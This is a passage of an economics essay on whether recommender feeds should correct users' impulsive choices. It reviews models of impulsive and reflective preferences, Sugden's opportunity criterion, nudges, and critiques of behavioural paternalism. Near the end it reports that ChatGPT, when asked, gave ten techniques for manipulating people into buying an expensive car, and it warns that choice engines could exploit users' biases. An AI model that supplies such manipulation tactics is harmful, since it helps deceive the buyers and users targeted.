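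Changes to the interface can provide evidence as well. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting breaks and measuring how many users leave straight after one, since users who still want more will carry on. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. The designer still has to assume that breaks and autoplay work this way, because the behavioural data alone don't show it.

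Kleinberg and colleagues cite *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, among the studies that document self-control problems with social media. They also cite it as experimental evidence that people induced to stay off social media don't appear less happy, and that some appear happier. This counts against the view that all use is good for the user, but a company can't use it to decide which posts to show. A company also shouldn't simply minimise unwanted use, because that goal is met when nobody opens the app. In the example where moreish clips are also more enjoyable, the best feed still leads to one unwanted item per session.

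### Inferring utility from return visits

A company may learn more from when users come back than from how long they stay. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues assume that a satisfying session increases a user's chance of returning and that this effect lasts a long time, while the effect of a session that was merely hard to stop soon wears off.

They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. If s is the time since a past visit, that visit adds the following amount to the rate at which the user now returns:

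α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

The first term belongs to system 1 and the second to system 2. Each α is the expected number of further visits that the session triggers through that system, and it depends on how well the items shown match the user's impulsive tastes or her considered ones. Each β is the rate at which that effect fades, and β₁ is assumed to be larger than β₂. In most of the simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive effect has fallen to about 2% of its initial size and the considered effect to about 37%. Once the company has estimated the user's considered tastes, it ranks items by those alone.

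Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a user's visit times and session contents are enough to recover both sets of tastes. The two effects must fade at different speeds, and the sessions must be varied enough to reveal her response to every feature of the items. What the company shows her must also not depend on when she visited before. Real feeds can easily break this last condition. X, for instance, removes posts that a user has already seen, so her earlier visits affect what she sees next.

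All the tests use synthetic data that the model itself generated. The method recovers the user's tastes and achieves the highest possible utility, while a system that mixes the two sets of tastes does much worse once they conflict. The method can't separate the two sets when the two effects fade at the same speed. It also needs a lot of data. One experiment uses 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user, and a real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many. A company could pool the records of similar users, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, but it would have to assume that their impulses are similar too.

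Even with enough data, the method works only if lasting effects are signs of utility. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that utility and long-term retention go together, but they leave out long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning whatever their experience. This omission could be serious, because Kleinberg and colleagues cite Allcott, Gentzkow and Song for the suggestion that habit formation may play a major role in overconsumption. If Ana returns to quarrels every night for a year out of habit, the model is likely to count the quarrels as useful to her.

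### Combining ratings with choices

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use ratings as a second source of information. They give each item an enrichment, which is its real value to the user, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. Both affect what she chooses and how she rates it afterwards:

Choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

Rating score = r × enrichment + (1 − r) × temptation

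The user chooses the option with the highest choice score, and her rating rises with the rating score. The central assumption is that r is greater than c, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

Suppose c is 0.25 and r is 0.75, and a video has a choice score of 7 and a rating score of 5. Solving the two equations gives an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 8. If we assume instead that temptation has no effect on ratings (r = 1), the same video has an enrichment of 5. The company doesn't observe c or r directly, so its estimate of how good the video is for her depends partly on how the model separates them.

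Anwar and colleagues' system recommends the item that leads to the highest expected enrichment, taking into account what the user would otherwise do. This may not be the most enriching item, because the user may not choose it. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it four months later, unwatched. Someone who would otherwise gamble online should get an entertaining science programme, because a lecture wouldn't keep him away from gambling. A student with an exam to revise for should get something dull enough to send her back to her books. The second recommendation follows directly from the objective, though few companies will like it.

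The system beats its rivals in simulations, including some based on MovieLens, a dataset of 32 million film ratings. The dataset doesn't record which films people turned down, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the choices. They also assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings, estimated each film's temptation from their own model, and treated the estimates as the truth when they compared the systems. The MovieLens test therefore shows that the method works well if the model is right, but doesn't test whether it is. They say the system suits services like YouTube and Netflix better than social networks, where a user has often consumed a post as soon as she sees it.

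### Leaving the correction to the user

If the company does not correct for impulses, perhaps the user can do it herself by ignoring what she doesn't want to see more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how much foresight this takes. In its model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, system 1 decides for how long, and the algorithm learns from her engagement how to maximise it.

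Suppose the feed can show Ana only news or the quarrel thread, and she wants news. She spends 4 minutes on news and 12 on the quarrel when she engages with them. If she always engages with both, a feed that maximises time spent will show her the quarrel. To get news, she has to engage with the quarrel less than a third of the time, so that it averages fewer than 4 minutes. Each time she skips it, she gives up any enjoyment it would have given her, and the benefit comes only later.

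Shirali proves that there is a critical horizon, which is how far ahead such a user must look to steer the algorithm towards what she wants. If she doesn't look that far ahead, the algorithm steers her towards content that serves its own objective. The horizon can be long, partly because the algorithm also learns from people who really do prefer the tempting item. A signal that takes the user a little effort can shorten it considerably. For example, the app could provide a button whose only use is to let her show that she doesn't want this kind of content, without having to leave.

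These are theoretical results about a user whose reflective side knows what it wants. But Shirali allows that side to want different things in different sessions, such as calm music while working and a favourite singer while relaxing. Ana might really want comedy at midnight and news at some other time. The company would then only have to correct for impulses within each session, rather than look for a single ranking behind everything she does. However, we could no longer use the model to decide whether her midnight or her Sunday choice should prevail when both concern the same evening.

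### The inner rational agent

Sugden thinks preference purification rests on a false picture of the mind, in which each person contains an inner rational agent with consistent and stable preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts what the agent does. The economist's job is to remove the effects of the shell. Sugden finds it psychologically implausible that people have such an inner agent. He developed the objection with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux in a 2016 paper, and Thoma discusses the version in Sugden's later book.

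A defender might reply that the agent doesn't have to exist, because we can ask what a person would choose if she were perfectly rational, well informed and strong-willed. Sugden calls this hypothetical person the SuperReasoner and doubts that even she would have consistent preferences. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes whichever comes first in the line, chocolate or a banana. She may know everything relevant about both and have no trouble controlling herself. If she fancies whatever she sees first, it is hard to find an error of reasoning that we could correct to learn which she really prefers.

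Kleinberg and colleagues' system 2 looks very much like an inner rational agent. It has stable preferences, plans ahead, and anticipates system 1's behaviour but can't always stop it. They say they are abstracting from the psychological details, which is a reasonable defence of a model that predicts session lengths. But they also treat system 2's preferences as the user's "actual" preferences, which is a claim about her welfare and needs a separate defence.

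Thoma turns Sugden's objection into a dilemma. If the hidden preferences are actual mental states, every inconsistency is a case of someone acting against her own better judgement, which is implausible. Many people make choices between gambles that violate expected utility theory, for example, without believing at the time that they should choose differently. If the preferences are instead hypothetical, the ones a person would have under better conditions, they may not reflect what she now thinks is good for her. Thoma imagines someone who would lose all desire to read and learn if she already knew everything publicly available. We can't infer from this whether reading is in her interest now.

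As a solution, Thoma suggests defining the hidden preferences as those a person would reach by reasoning well, with good information, from her existing attitudes while keeping the most basic ones unchanged. Her welfare would then depend on those underlying attitudes. A defender of purification would still have to show that this reasoning usually leads to one consistent ranking.

Thoma uses this argument to defend Bernheim and Rangel, whom Sugden criticises along with the purifiers, not to save purification in general. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can leave two options unranked, so it doesn't require everyone's reasoning to produce a complete ranking. Thoma concludes that Sugden's criticism doesn't justify giving up on judging outcomes by people's own interests, which his alternative standard does.

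The objection seems to have less force against models of self-control than against purification in general. Thoma denies that every inconsistency involves acting against one's better judgement, but some surely do. Anwar and colleagues cite reports from YouTube users who felt "sucked down a rabbit hole" and kept watching videos they considered mediocre. Someone who thinks "I should stop" while she scrolls has an actual judgement that conflicts with her behaviour, and a model can try to recover it without inventing an inner agent. There is much less evidence of such a judgement when a user merely picks different posts because their order has changed.

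### Two models of Ana

Even if hidden preferences exist, Bernheim's objection remains. Models that fit the same choices can imply different conclusions about welfare. This happens with Ana's three rankings. The two models below give each item a true value and add a pull that depends on when she chooses. She picks the item with the highest total.

| | News | Comedy | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: true value | 3 | 2 | 1 |
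| Model 1: pull at midnight | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Model 1: pull at lunch | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Model 1: pull on Sunday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2: true value | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Model 2: pull at midnight | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Model 2: pull at lunch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2: pull on Sunday | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In Model 1, Ana wants news, but comedy tempts her whenever she is about to watch something. In Model 2, she wants comedy, but on Sundays she likes to think of herself as someone who reads the news. Both models reproduce all three of her rankings, but the company should show her news if Model 1 is right and comedy if Model 2 is right. A model of this kind supports showing her news only if the designer assumes her Sunday ranking is the true one.

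More data would help only if the designer already knew how the data relate to Ana's welfare. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slow effect on return visits is the one that reflects utility, and Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings reflect it better than choices do. Either assumption may be right, but someone who thinks that Ana's ratings express her self-image can fit the same ratings with Model 2.

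Anwar and colleagues deny that their system is paternalistic. They say the decision is about which self to serve, and suggest that users could choose at the outset between their system and one based on engagement. They expect the self that makes this choice always to pick their system. But that depends on which self is choosing, since Ana might well pick it on a Sunday but might not at midnight.

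The designer could instead exclude her midnight choices from the welfare-relevant domain without modelling them, but he would need to justify that too.

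## Sugden: judge a feed by what it lets users choose

Sugden's standard concerns only what Ana is able to choose, so the company doesn't have to decide which of her choices shows what is good for her. It would still have to decide that if it excluded her midnight choices or modelled them as temptation. Sugden (2004) proposed the standard in *The opportunity criterion* and developed it in his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018).

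### Advice for citizens, not planners

*The behavioural economist and the social planner* describes how welfare economists conventionally address a social planner, imagined as a benevolent despot trying to maximise society's well-being. This planner needs to know what is good for each person, so conflicting choices are a serious problem for him. Sugden instead addresses individual citizens, who want to know what markets and governments can do for them. He calls this approach contractarian because he treats citizens as parties to possible agreements among themselves.

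In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden compares his advice to a financial adviser's. A thirty-year-old woman choosing a pension doesn't know whether at eighty she will want to pay for care, help her children buy homes or leave her money to stray dogs. She can still see that a larger pension is better, because it will let her do more of whatever she wants then. Her adviser can tell her this without having any view about what matters in life.

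Ana is in a similar position when she signs up for an app. She can't predict what she will want on a given night, but she has a reason to prefer an app that offers more. The pension is an easier case, though, because a larger pension can buy everything that a smaller one can, whereas a new feed usually drops some posts to make room for others.

The argument also depends on a view of responsibility. Sugden's ideal person treats the preferences she will act on in the future as her own, even if she can't predict them or would rather not have them. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a reply to the economist Christian Schubert, Sugden describes this as delegating future decisions to her future self. She may deliberate carefully when the time comes, or cultivate better tastes before then, but she doesn't complain to others about the results of her own choices. He admits that he may have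 presented this ideal too uncritically. If Ana accepts this ideal, she can say that more opportunity is in her interest without first reconciling her midnight and Sunday preferences.

### Comparing sets of options

As Thoma states the criterion, a person's welfare increases whenever her opportunity set, O, strictly expands:

O′ is better for her than O if O ⊂ O′

In other words, O′ contains everything in O and at least one more option. An added option has to be one she could conceivably want, so the same goods at a higher price would not count. If each set contains something the other lacks, the criterion does not rank them. Thoma notes that Sugden offers no other method for comparing such individual sets.

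The results for Ana show how little her actual choices matter.

| Menus | Verdict | What Ana picks at midnight, at lunch and on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| {N, C, T} and {C, T} | The first is better | C, C, N from the first; C, C, C from the second |
| {N, C, T} and {N, C} | The first is better | C, C, N from both |
| {N, C} and {C, T} | No ranking | C, C, N from the first; C, C, C from the second |

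By this criterion, the company would make Ana worse off by removing the quarrel thread from the full menu, although she never picks it when comedy is available. The last comparison is stranger, because the criterion doesn't favour {N, C} over {C, T} even though only {N, C} contains everything she ever picks from the full menu. Sugden would reply that she may one day want the quarrel thread, and that nobody has to predict whether she will.

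Bernheim suspects that Sugden's approach will often fail to rank options, as P* does when every choice counts. Sugden replies that his model doesn't refer to actual choices, so inconsistent choices can't cause this problem. He is right, but comparisons can also fail when each menu contains an option the other lacks, which is very common among feeds.

### How traders serve inconsistent consumers

Economists have often thought of inconsistent people as easy to exploit. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. A trader can charge her a small fee for each swap until she is back to the item she started with but has less money, which economists call a money pump. In Sugden's 2004 model, rational arbitrageurs compete to profit from consumers like her, and the resulting equilibrium satisfies an opportunity criterion for the economy as a whole. He suggests that with enough competition,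 money pumps are benign overall.

In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, Sugden describes a simpler model, built with Ben McQuillin, that shows how this can happen. Its consumers are identical, and each starts with one unit of wine and one unit of money, which stands for everything else they might consume. They can store both goods, and they consume them over two periods. In period 1 they weight money three times as heavily as wine and plan as if this will not change. In period 2 the weights are reversed.

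Without traders, wine costs 1/3 of a unit of money in period 1 and 3 units in period 2, and everyone consumes half a unit of each good in each period. If traders foresee the change in tastes, they buy wine in period 1 and sell it in period 2, which raises the first price and lowers the second. They compete until wine costs 1 unit of money in both periods and they make no profit. Each consumer sells half a unit of wine in period 1 and buys half a unit back in period 2 at the same price, drinking 0.25 units in the first period and 0.75 in the second.

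Whether this is good for him depends on when we ask. His utility in period 1, which also covers what he plans to consume in period 2, is

½(¾ ln m₁ + ¼ ln w₁) + ½(¾ ln m₂ + ¼ ln w₂)

where m and w are the money and wine he consumes in each period. This comes to −0.69 without traders and −0.84 with them, so by his own earlier standard the traders have made him worse off. They helped him to drink wine that he had not planned to drink.

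Sugden answers that each period's self has authority only over that period's decisions. The earlier self decides what to consume now and what to pass on, and the later self decides what to do with what it receives. By this standard, the consumer got what he wanted both times. In behavioural economics terms, the market serves the "Doer", who acts in the moment, rather than the "Planner", who thinks ahead, and critics of feeds object to much the same thing.

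The general result doesn't depend on these particular tastes. In *Disengaging liberalism from rationality*, Sugden explains it for a market in which each good has one price and total purchases equal total sales. Any group of consumers in such a market can make any exchange among themselves that they might conceivably all want, except exchanges in which someone obviously loses money.

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and Joe and Jane complain that they couldn't trade his three apples for her two pears. At market prices, Joe would gain $1 from this swap and Jane would lose $1. Jane has no reason to want it, because she could sell her pears for $4, buy three apples for $3 and keep $1. If Joe offers four apples, neither gains or loses value, but each could make the same trade on the market. The same argument works for any number of people and goods, because an exchange within a group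 does not change the total value of what the group holds. It requires only that people don't give up money for nothing, not that their preferences are consistent.

The theorem concerns what people can achieve together by trading, which Sugden calls interactive opportunity. It doesn't imply that each person's own set of options is as large as it could be. When others change what they buy, prices move, and a person's options may shrink.

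### A feed is not this kind of market

The gains and losses in the proof can't be calculated without prices, and Ana pays no price for a post. Advertisers pay for her attention, but she can't offer the company more for news and less for quarrels, or buy a better place in the feed from another user. The 12 minutes she spends on a quarrel thread aren't a price either, because she never agreed to them in advance.

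If we treated attention as the currency, the theorem would require that users don't spend minutes for nothing. But in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users do this once their reflective side wants to stop.

The theorem also needs sellers who compete without colluding. Several apps compete for Ana, and a company that annoys her enough may lose her, but within each app one company ranks all the posts. A rival that notices on Sunday that she would like more news can't offer her a different order of those posts. Free entry is limited for the same reason, since a newcomer with a better ranking would first have to persuade the people she follows to post on its app.

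Sugden's argument can still hold when there is only one seller. He adapts an example of a toll bridge that the French engineer Jules Dupuit published in 1844. Legislators approve the bridge on condition that its tolls just cover its costs and fall most heavily on those willing to pay most. Sugden thinks this arrangement roughly reproduces what a competitive market does. But a free feed charges users nothing, so a regulator has no comparable charges to approve.

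A company therefore can't cite the market theorem to defend ranking by engagement. Sugden's example of a seaside café might help it more. The owner sees a good weather forecast on Friday and buys extra crab for people who currently have other plans but will come on impulse the next day. A feed that prepares comedy for Ana's midnight visit, while she is still planning to read the news, seems to do the same.

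Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who recommend "nudging" people towards better choices, describe how the smell of a Cinnabon stand at Chicago's O'Hare Airport draws travellers away from the fruit and yoghurt across the walkway. Sugden defends the stand. He argues that a delayed traveller really does want a bun when he smells it, even if he didn't want one an hour earlier and will regret it later. The firm foresaw this desire and gave him an opportunity to satisfy it. Sugden regards non-deceptive persuasion as a normal part of life in a free society.

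The comparison is weaker for a ranked feed. Cinnabon does not control the walkway, and the traveller can see the fruit stand and walk over to it. A company that ranks posts decides which ones its users see, so the defence works only if users can still easily reach the others.

### What the criterion implies for ranking

Suppose Ana can find every post by searching. Her opportunity set then contains all the posts. A ranking that puts news first gives her the same set as one that puts it four hundredth, so the criterion rates the two rankings equally.

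Suppose instead that only the top k posts count as reachable. Two different lists of k posts can never contain one another, so the criterion again does not rank them. This is true even if the company replaces one piece of spam with the best article Ana would read all year.

A designer might try to avoid this by counting the time it takes to reach each post. Ana's options would then be pairs, such as "news after one minute" and "news after ten minutes", and reaching the same post sooner would count as an improvement. This extension is not Sugden's, but it resembles his treatment of money, in which getting the same item for less is better. A better search tool can make some posts quicker to reach without delaying any others. But the extension doesn't help to compare orderings, because the positions of k posts always add up to 1 + 2 + … + k, so moving one post up must move at least one other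 down.

The criterion does favour additions. An app improves if it lengthens the list while keeping all the old posts, or if it adds a search box or a chronological tab. The most useful addition may be an alternative ranker. If the app has only ranking R₁, adding R₂ expands Ana's set from {R₁} to {R₁, R₂}, whatever experiments show about how well people choose between rankers. Replacing R₁ with R₂ is not an improvement, because she loses the old ranking. The criterion also can't determine which ranking should be the default.

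A company could try to satisfy the criterion with a chronological tab hidden five menus deep. Sugden's definition partly protects against this, because an option must be something Ana has the power to bring about. If she doesn't know the tab exists, it is doubtful that she has this power.

Sugden's group standard may add something here, because he sketches a way to say that interactive opportunity has increased even when some individuals' opportunity sets shrink. For example, if two economies that could not trade with each other remove the barrier and reach a common equilibrium, people in each gain opportunities to trade with people in the other. An app that lets outsiders offer their own rankers removes a similar barrier between Ana and anyone who might rank posts for her. This is a reason to let outsiders offer rankers, but it gives no reason to prefer one ranking to another.

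### Long menus and temptation

If more options are always better, a menu can never be too long. The best-known evidence against this is Iyengar and Lepper's jam experiment, in which shoppers were less likely to buy after visiting a tasting booth with twenty-four jams than one with six. Sugden replies that later research has not replicated the result. He also doubts that it could hold generally, since Wal-Mart and Amazon have succeeded by offering enormous ranges.

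This is a good reply to the claim that people dislike large stocks, but less convincing for long lists, because Amazon's customers search the catalogue and see only a small part of it at a time. Sales also can't settle the issue if long menus work by catching people's impulses, as Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, because impulsive purchases count as sales too.

Temptation is harder for Sugden to deal with. Suppose that on Sunday Ana wants the app to block quarrel threads after eleven at night. If she can lift the block at midnight, she keeps all her options but may still read the threads. A block she can't lift may work, but it takes away an option. In Sugden's formal analysis, the opportunity to restrict one's own future opportunities has no value, so a block she can't lift counts for nothing, even if it is the tool she wants most.

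She also cannot rely on a market to provide an effective constraint. Sugden acknowledges that firms will sell constraints to people who want them, but will later sell the same people ways to escape them. Some constraints work only if the law prohibits certain transactions. Ana's block has a similar weakness if another app will show her quarrels at midnight.

Sugden accepts that people sometimes want outside constraints, for instance against addictive products, and that the criterion may need amending for these cases. But he considers them exceptional, and thinks people far more often choose inconsistently without any wish to be constrained. He is often puzzled that his critics pay so little attention to these people. In his later response to comments, he concedes that the book's scepticism about how often people acknowledge self-control problems was "perhaps too casual".

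I doubt that these cases are exceptional in feeds, given the evidence of self-control problems from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, among others. Many reversals may still be harmless, like picking whichever clip comes first, but a standard for feeds also has to deal with the harmful ones.

Sugden's remarks on regulation suggest a way to do this. Most people would admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they might approve of a regulator that makes the most important clauses stand out. But Sugden objects to fuel-economy rules for cars when they are justified by the claim that buyers neglect fuel costs, unless the buyers agree that they do. By this test, a company may offer Ana a binding block that she asks for, but it may quietly demote quarrels for her own good only if she accepts that she has a problem with them. This seems a reasonable rule, but it depends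 on what Ana acknowledges about herself, not on the size of her opportunity set.

### Feeling in control

Other critics think opportunity is too weak a standard even for people who are not tempted. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but insufficient. Sugden understands agency as a person's sense of being in control of her actions. The paper uses self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that emphasises felt autonomy and competence, to argue that to feel in control, people need certain capabilities as well as options. An app with forty settings gives Ana more options than one with three, but she may feel less in control if she can't tell what any of the forty does.

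Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo have made a similar criticism, and Sugden accepts much of their psychology. He agrees that feeling competent and autonomous contributes to most people's well-being, and that manageable challenges and clear feedback help. But he thinks people can pursue this feeling through the choices they make, such as turning down a better-paid job for a more interesting one. He doesn't think a theory of opportunity has to include advice about this feeling or about health, though both contribute to well-being.

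He also denies that people need to endorse their preferences on reflection to be autonomous. If Ana feels in control while she watches comedy at midnight, having planned something else on Sunday does not make her less autonomous.

The job example works because both kinds of job are on offer. Ana can choose a feed that gives her more control only if somebody provides one, and a company that faces no rival rankers may have little reason to. So the autonomy objection supports Sugden's case for adding rankers. But the objection is still a problem for the designer of a single feed, because two versions might have the same posts and settings but explain those settings very differently. Ana might feel in control of one version and lost in the other, and the criterion could not rank them.

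Dold and Rizzo also imagine a small German town where a hypermarket opens. Adapting their example, Sugden concedes that his book doesn't consider how the shop might change its customers' tastes, or how that change might spread to people who never go there. He also finds it credible that residents would vote to keep their traditional shops and still buy from the hypermarket. He says he is advising people as buyers and sellers, but he doesn't claim that what they want in that role has more authority than what they want as voters. In the same way, Ana might vote for limits on quarrel threads and go on opening them at midnight. The company couldn't use Sugden's argument to dismiss her vote as a mistake.

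## Other anti-paternalist standards: users' own judgement and respect for how they choose

Sugden would judge a feed by the options it gives Ana. A company could also ask her whether a change has made her better off. Thaler and Sunstein propose this test in *Nudge* (2008) for nudges, which are changes in presentation that steer people without taking any option away. They say a nudge should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves".

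In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sunstein (2018) says that he and Thaler embrace a mild paternalism and use the "as judged by themselves" test to limit it. He compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but leaves the destination to her. Sugden replies that if all the expertise we pay for, from a road atlas to a gardener, is paternalistic, the word loses any useful meaning. Whatever we call the test, a feed company needs to know whether it can use Ana's judgement to decide what to show her.

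### Whose judgement, and when?

Sugden objects that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of "as judged by themselves". Sometimes they mean what a person actually thinks, even while she gives in to temptation. Sugden accepts this meaning but doubts that it covers many cases. At other times they mean what she would think if she were fully informed and made no errors. This covers far more cases, but it again relies on the hidden preferences that Sugden rejects and requires somebody else to decide what counts as her error.

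Sunstein replies that the answer depends on the case, and that some people have clear preferences before the nudge. In his example, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medication but sometimes forgets. His doctor sends him reminders, and he is glad to get them. Similarly, Ana may want to see everything her sister posts but keep missing it because her sister posts at odd hours. If the app moves those posts to the top, it gives Ana what she already wanted.

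Sugden agrees that the test works here, although he thinks what matters is that the preference holds in every context, not that it came first. Replacing the quarrel thread with comedy also passes his version of the test, as it passes Bernheim and Rangel's criterion.

Sunstein also thinks the test works for people who know they have a self-control problem. If Ana wants to stop scrolling at eleven, and at half past is still scrolling but thinks she should stop, a pause in the feed helps her do what she thinks best. Sugden agrees, but he and Sunstein disagree about how common such people are. In a survey of about 200 online workers, Sunstein asked whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% said yes. Sugden objects that the question covered every part of life and any issue, however small. It also began with "Many people believe", which he calls a classic nudge.

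Sugden would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. He cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, whose "panic button" locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly 0.1% of users. Even if nobody used the button twice, fewer than 6% of users would use it in a year. The figure probably understates the problem, since some gamblers won't know about the button and others won't want it when they need it. If a feed company offered time limits and didn't hide them, it could collect the same kind of evidence by counting how many users set them.

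### When the feed produces the judgement

The test is hard to apply when a person has no clear preference until somebody nudges her. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and does not want to switch. In a parallel world, the employer enrols her in an expensive plan with better cover, and she likes that one too.

Something similar could happen to Ana if the company made news or comedy the default for a month. These are answers she might give at the end of the month.

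| Default for the month | Her view of news first | Her view of comedy first |
|---|---|---|
| News first | Better | Worse |
| Comedy first | Worse | Better |

Ana will say the company picked the right default whichever one it picks, so the company can't use the test to choose between them. It can still use the test to rule out a default that she would dislike afterwards, as she might if the app always opened with a quarrel. Sunstein accepts that when people would endorse either default, a designer needs to inquire further into welfare, or into what informed people select when they choose actively.

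Sugden thinks the problem is worse than this, because a person's judgement can change again after a nudge. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Sugden points out that just before the operation, Thomas may read a website that stresses the risks, and wish he had refused. Similarly, Ana might be happy with news first until she sees a friend laughing at a comedy feed. Her judgement depends on the context, so the company can't use it to decide which context to put her in.

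A company could try to learn from users whose choices do not depend on the default. Sunstein's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) describes how Jacob Goldin separates these "consistent choosers" from people who go along with the default. Suppose the company randomly assigns each user a default of news or comedy. Of the users who start with news, 20% switch to comedy, and of those who start with comedy, 30% switch to news. If nobody switches merely to defy the default, 20% of users want comedy either way, 30% want news either way, and 50% keep what they get. Among the consistent choosers, 60% prefer news, so the company might make it the default.

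This is useful evidence about the 50% who chose. But the default matters mainly to the other 50%, and the company has to assume that they resemble the first group. Sunstein adds that consistent choosers may also harm their own welfare, for instance through impatience or unrealistic optimism.

### Choice engines

Sunstein has since suggested that AI could tailor help to each person. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) defines a choice engine as a tool that lets someone provide information about herself and what she wants, and then recommends one or more options. A laptop buyer might ask for a price below $1,200, a weight below three pounds and eight hours of battery life. A choice engine for posts would begin by asking Ana what she wants from the app.

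His main reason is that measures aimed at everybody can miss the people they are meant to help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks, for example, can have a larger effect on people without self-control problems than on people with them. The average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid the warnings. A notice telling every user to take a break could fail in the same way, but a choice engine could show it only to those who benefit.

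Sunstein allows for different degrees of paternalism. A feed's engine might offer Ana a menu of rankings, set one as the default, make her click through several warnings before she opens a quarrel, or block quarrels altogether. Each option still requires a decision about whether to follow what she says on Sunday or what she says at midnight. Sunstein treats excessive concern for the present as a mistake, but he acknowledges that this assumes she is the same person over time and should add up the well-being of her present and future selves. An engine that treated her midnight choices as impatience would therefore favour what she says on Sunday, and at midnight she could reasonably question that.

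Sunstein names three risks:

- The engine may be too coarse, relying on a few cues such as age and income.
- It may have behavioural biases of its own, and there is evidence that language models share some of ours.
- Its designers may want people's time or money, and exploit their biases instead of correcting them.

To illustrate the danger of manipulation, he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car. It gave ten techniques and some remarks about ethics. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) repeats the warning about manipulation and adds that illiberal AI already exists.

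Self-interest seems the most serious of these risks for a feed, because the company earns advertising money from the time its engine is supposed to help users control. Sunstein wants legal safeguards, such as restrictions on options that are clearly worse than others on offer. Such restrictions are easier to apply to pension plans with high fees than to posts. The quarrel thread is worse than comedy if judged by Ana's choices, but it is the company's best item if judged by the minutes she spends on it.

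### Inconsistency without error

Sunstein's engine corrects mistakes, so somebody has to identify them. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that this is much harder than advocates of nudging suppose. They reject the idea that a rational person must have complete and consistent preferences, and propose "inclusive rationality" instead. They define this, as quoted in the review *Nudges as paradigmatic i-frame policies*, as purposeful behaviour based on a person's own preferences and beliefs, within the limits of her mind and circumstances. They think inconsistency harms people only occasionally, as when a trader exploits it with a money pump.

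Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, give two explanations for a choice reversal that don't imply a mistake. The person may see a relevant difference between situations that the analyst treats as equivalent, or she may not have made up her mind. An apparent lapse can also be part of a plan, as when someone's diet allows dessert only at weekends. If Ana allows herself comedy at midnight because she has read the news all day, her reversal needs no correction.

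Even a real error may have several possible corrections. Rizzo and Whitman, like Bernheim, doubt that conflicting choices can show whether someone is really patient or impatient, and they add that the right answer may lie in between. They compare a planner who tries to correct people's choices to the central planners that the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised. Hayek argued that central planners could never gather the local knowledge scattered among millions of people. A planner who corrects biases would similarly have to know how large each person's bias is, what that person already does about it and how they will respond to the correction.

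All of this applies to feeds. Suppose Ana leaves her phone in the kitchen on most nights. The company sees only the nights when she keeps it with her, and may conclude that she has no self-control. If it then hides quarrels from her feed after eleven, she may find them on another app, or stop leaving her phone in the kitchen. Correcting one bias can also do harm when another was offsetting it. Someone who cares too little about the future may still work hard because she overestimates the rewards, and if we correct only her optimism, she may give up.

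People also differ in the direction of their biases. Rizzo and Whitman cite a study by Stango and Zinman in which 29% of participants gave too much weight to the present in decisions about money, while 37% gave too much weight to the future. A uniform correction for impatience would have made the second group's bias worse. The same study found more variation within demographic groups than between them, so it is risky to infer what people who follow defaults want from the choices of consistent choosers of the same age or income.

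### A designer who cannot avoid ranking

Rizzo and Whitman address governments, which can often leave people alone. A feed company can't, because it has to put some post first. Even chronological order favours accounts that post often. Going back to optimising watch time also needs as much justification as any correction does.

The company does know more than a legislator, and it can set a different ranking for each user, which somewhat weakens the objection to one-size-fits-all policy. But its records show what Ana did on the app, not why she did it or how she manages the rest of her evening. Hayek's argument also relied on motive. Owners of firms learn about their own costs because they gain or lose from their decisions, whereas a feed company can profit from a mistake that harms only Ana.

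For a designer, the most useful part of Rizzo and Whitman's work is the order of inquiry set out in the review. An analyst should first look for signs that people are already in control of their choices. If there are none, the analyst should ask whether people's stated wish to behave differently is real or just talk. The analyst should consider paternalism only if the wish is real and people can't find a remedy themselves.

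For the quarrel thread, the company would first check whether users who complain about quarrels already mute them. It would then offer a filter and see who keeps it on. It would not quietly demote quarrels for everyone on the grounds that people choose inconsistently. This procedure is sensible and fits Sugden's suggestion about panic buttons.

The procedure has a serious weakness, though. According to the review, inclusive rationality is so broad that an analyst may never be able to show that someone has made a mistake, and Rizzo and Whitman don't say whether later regret proves that a wish was real. A government that can't reach the last step leaves things as they are, but a feed designer who gets stuck still has to rank the posts, and the procedure provides no ranking to start from.

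### How a choice comes about

Suppose two apps show Ana the same thirty posts in the same order. On the first, she picked the ranking after reading an honest description of it. On the second, the company told her that the posts were "what your friends are talking about", when it had selected them to keep her watching. The second company has wronged her, even though she has the same options on both apps and may watch the same posts.

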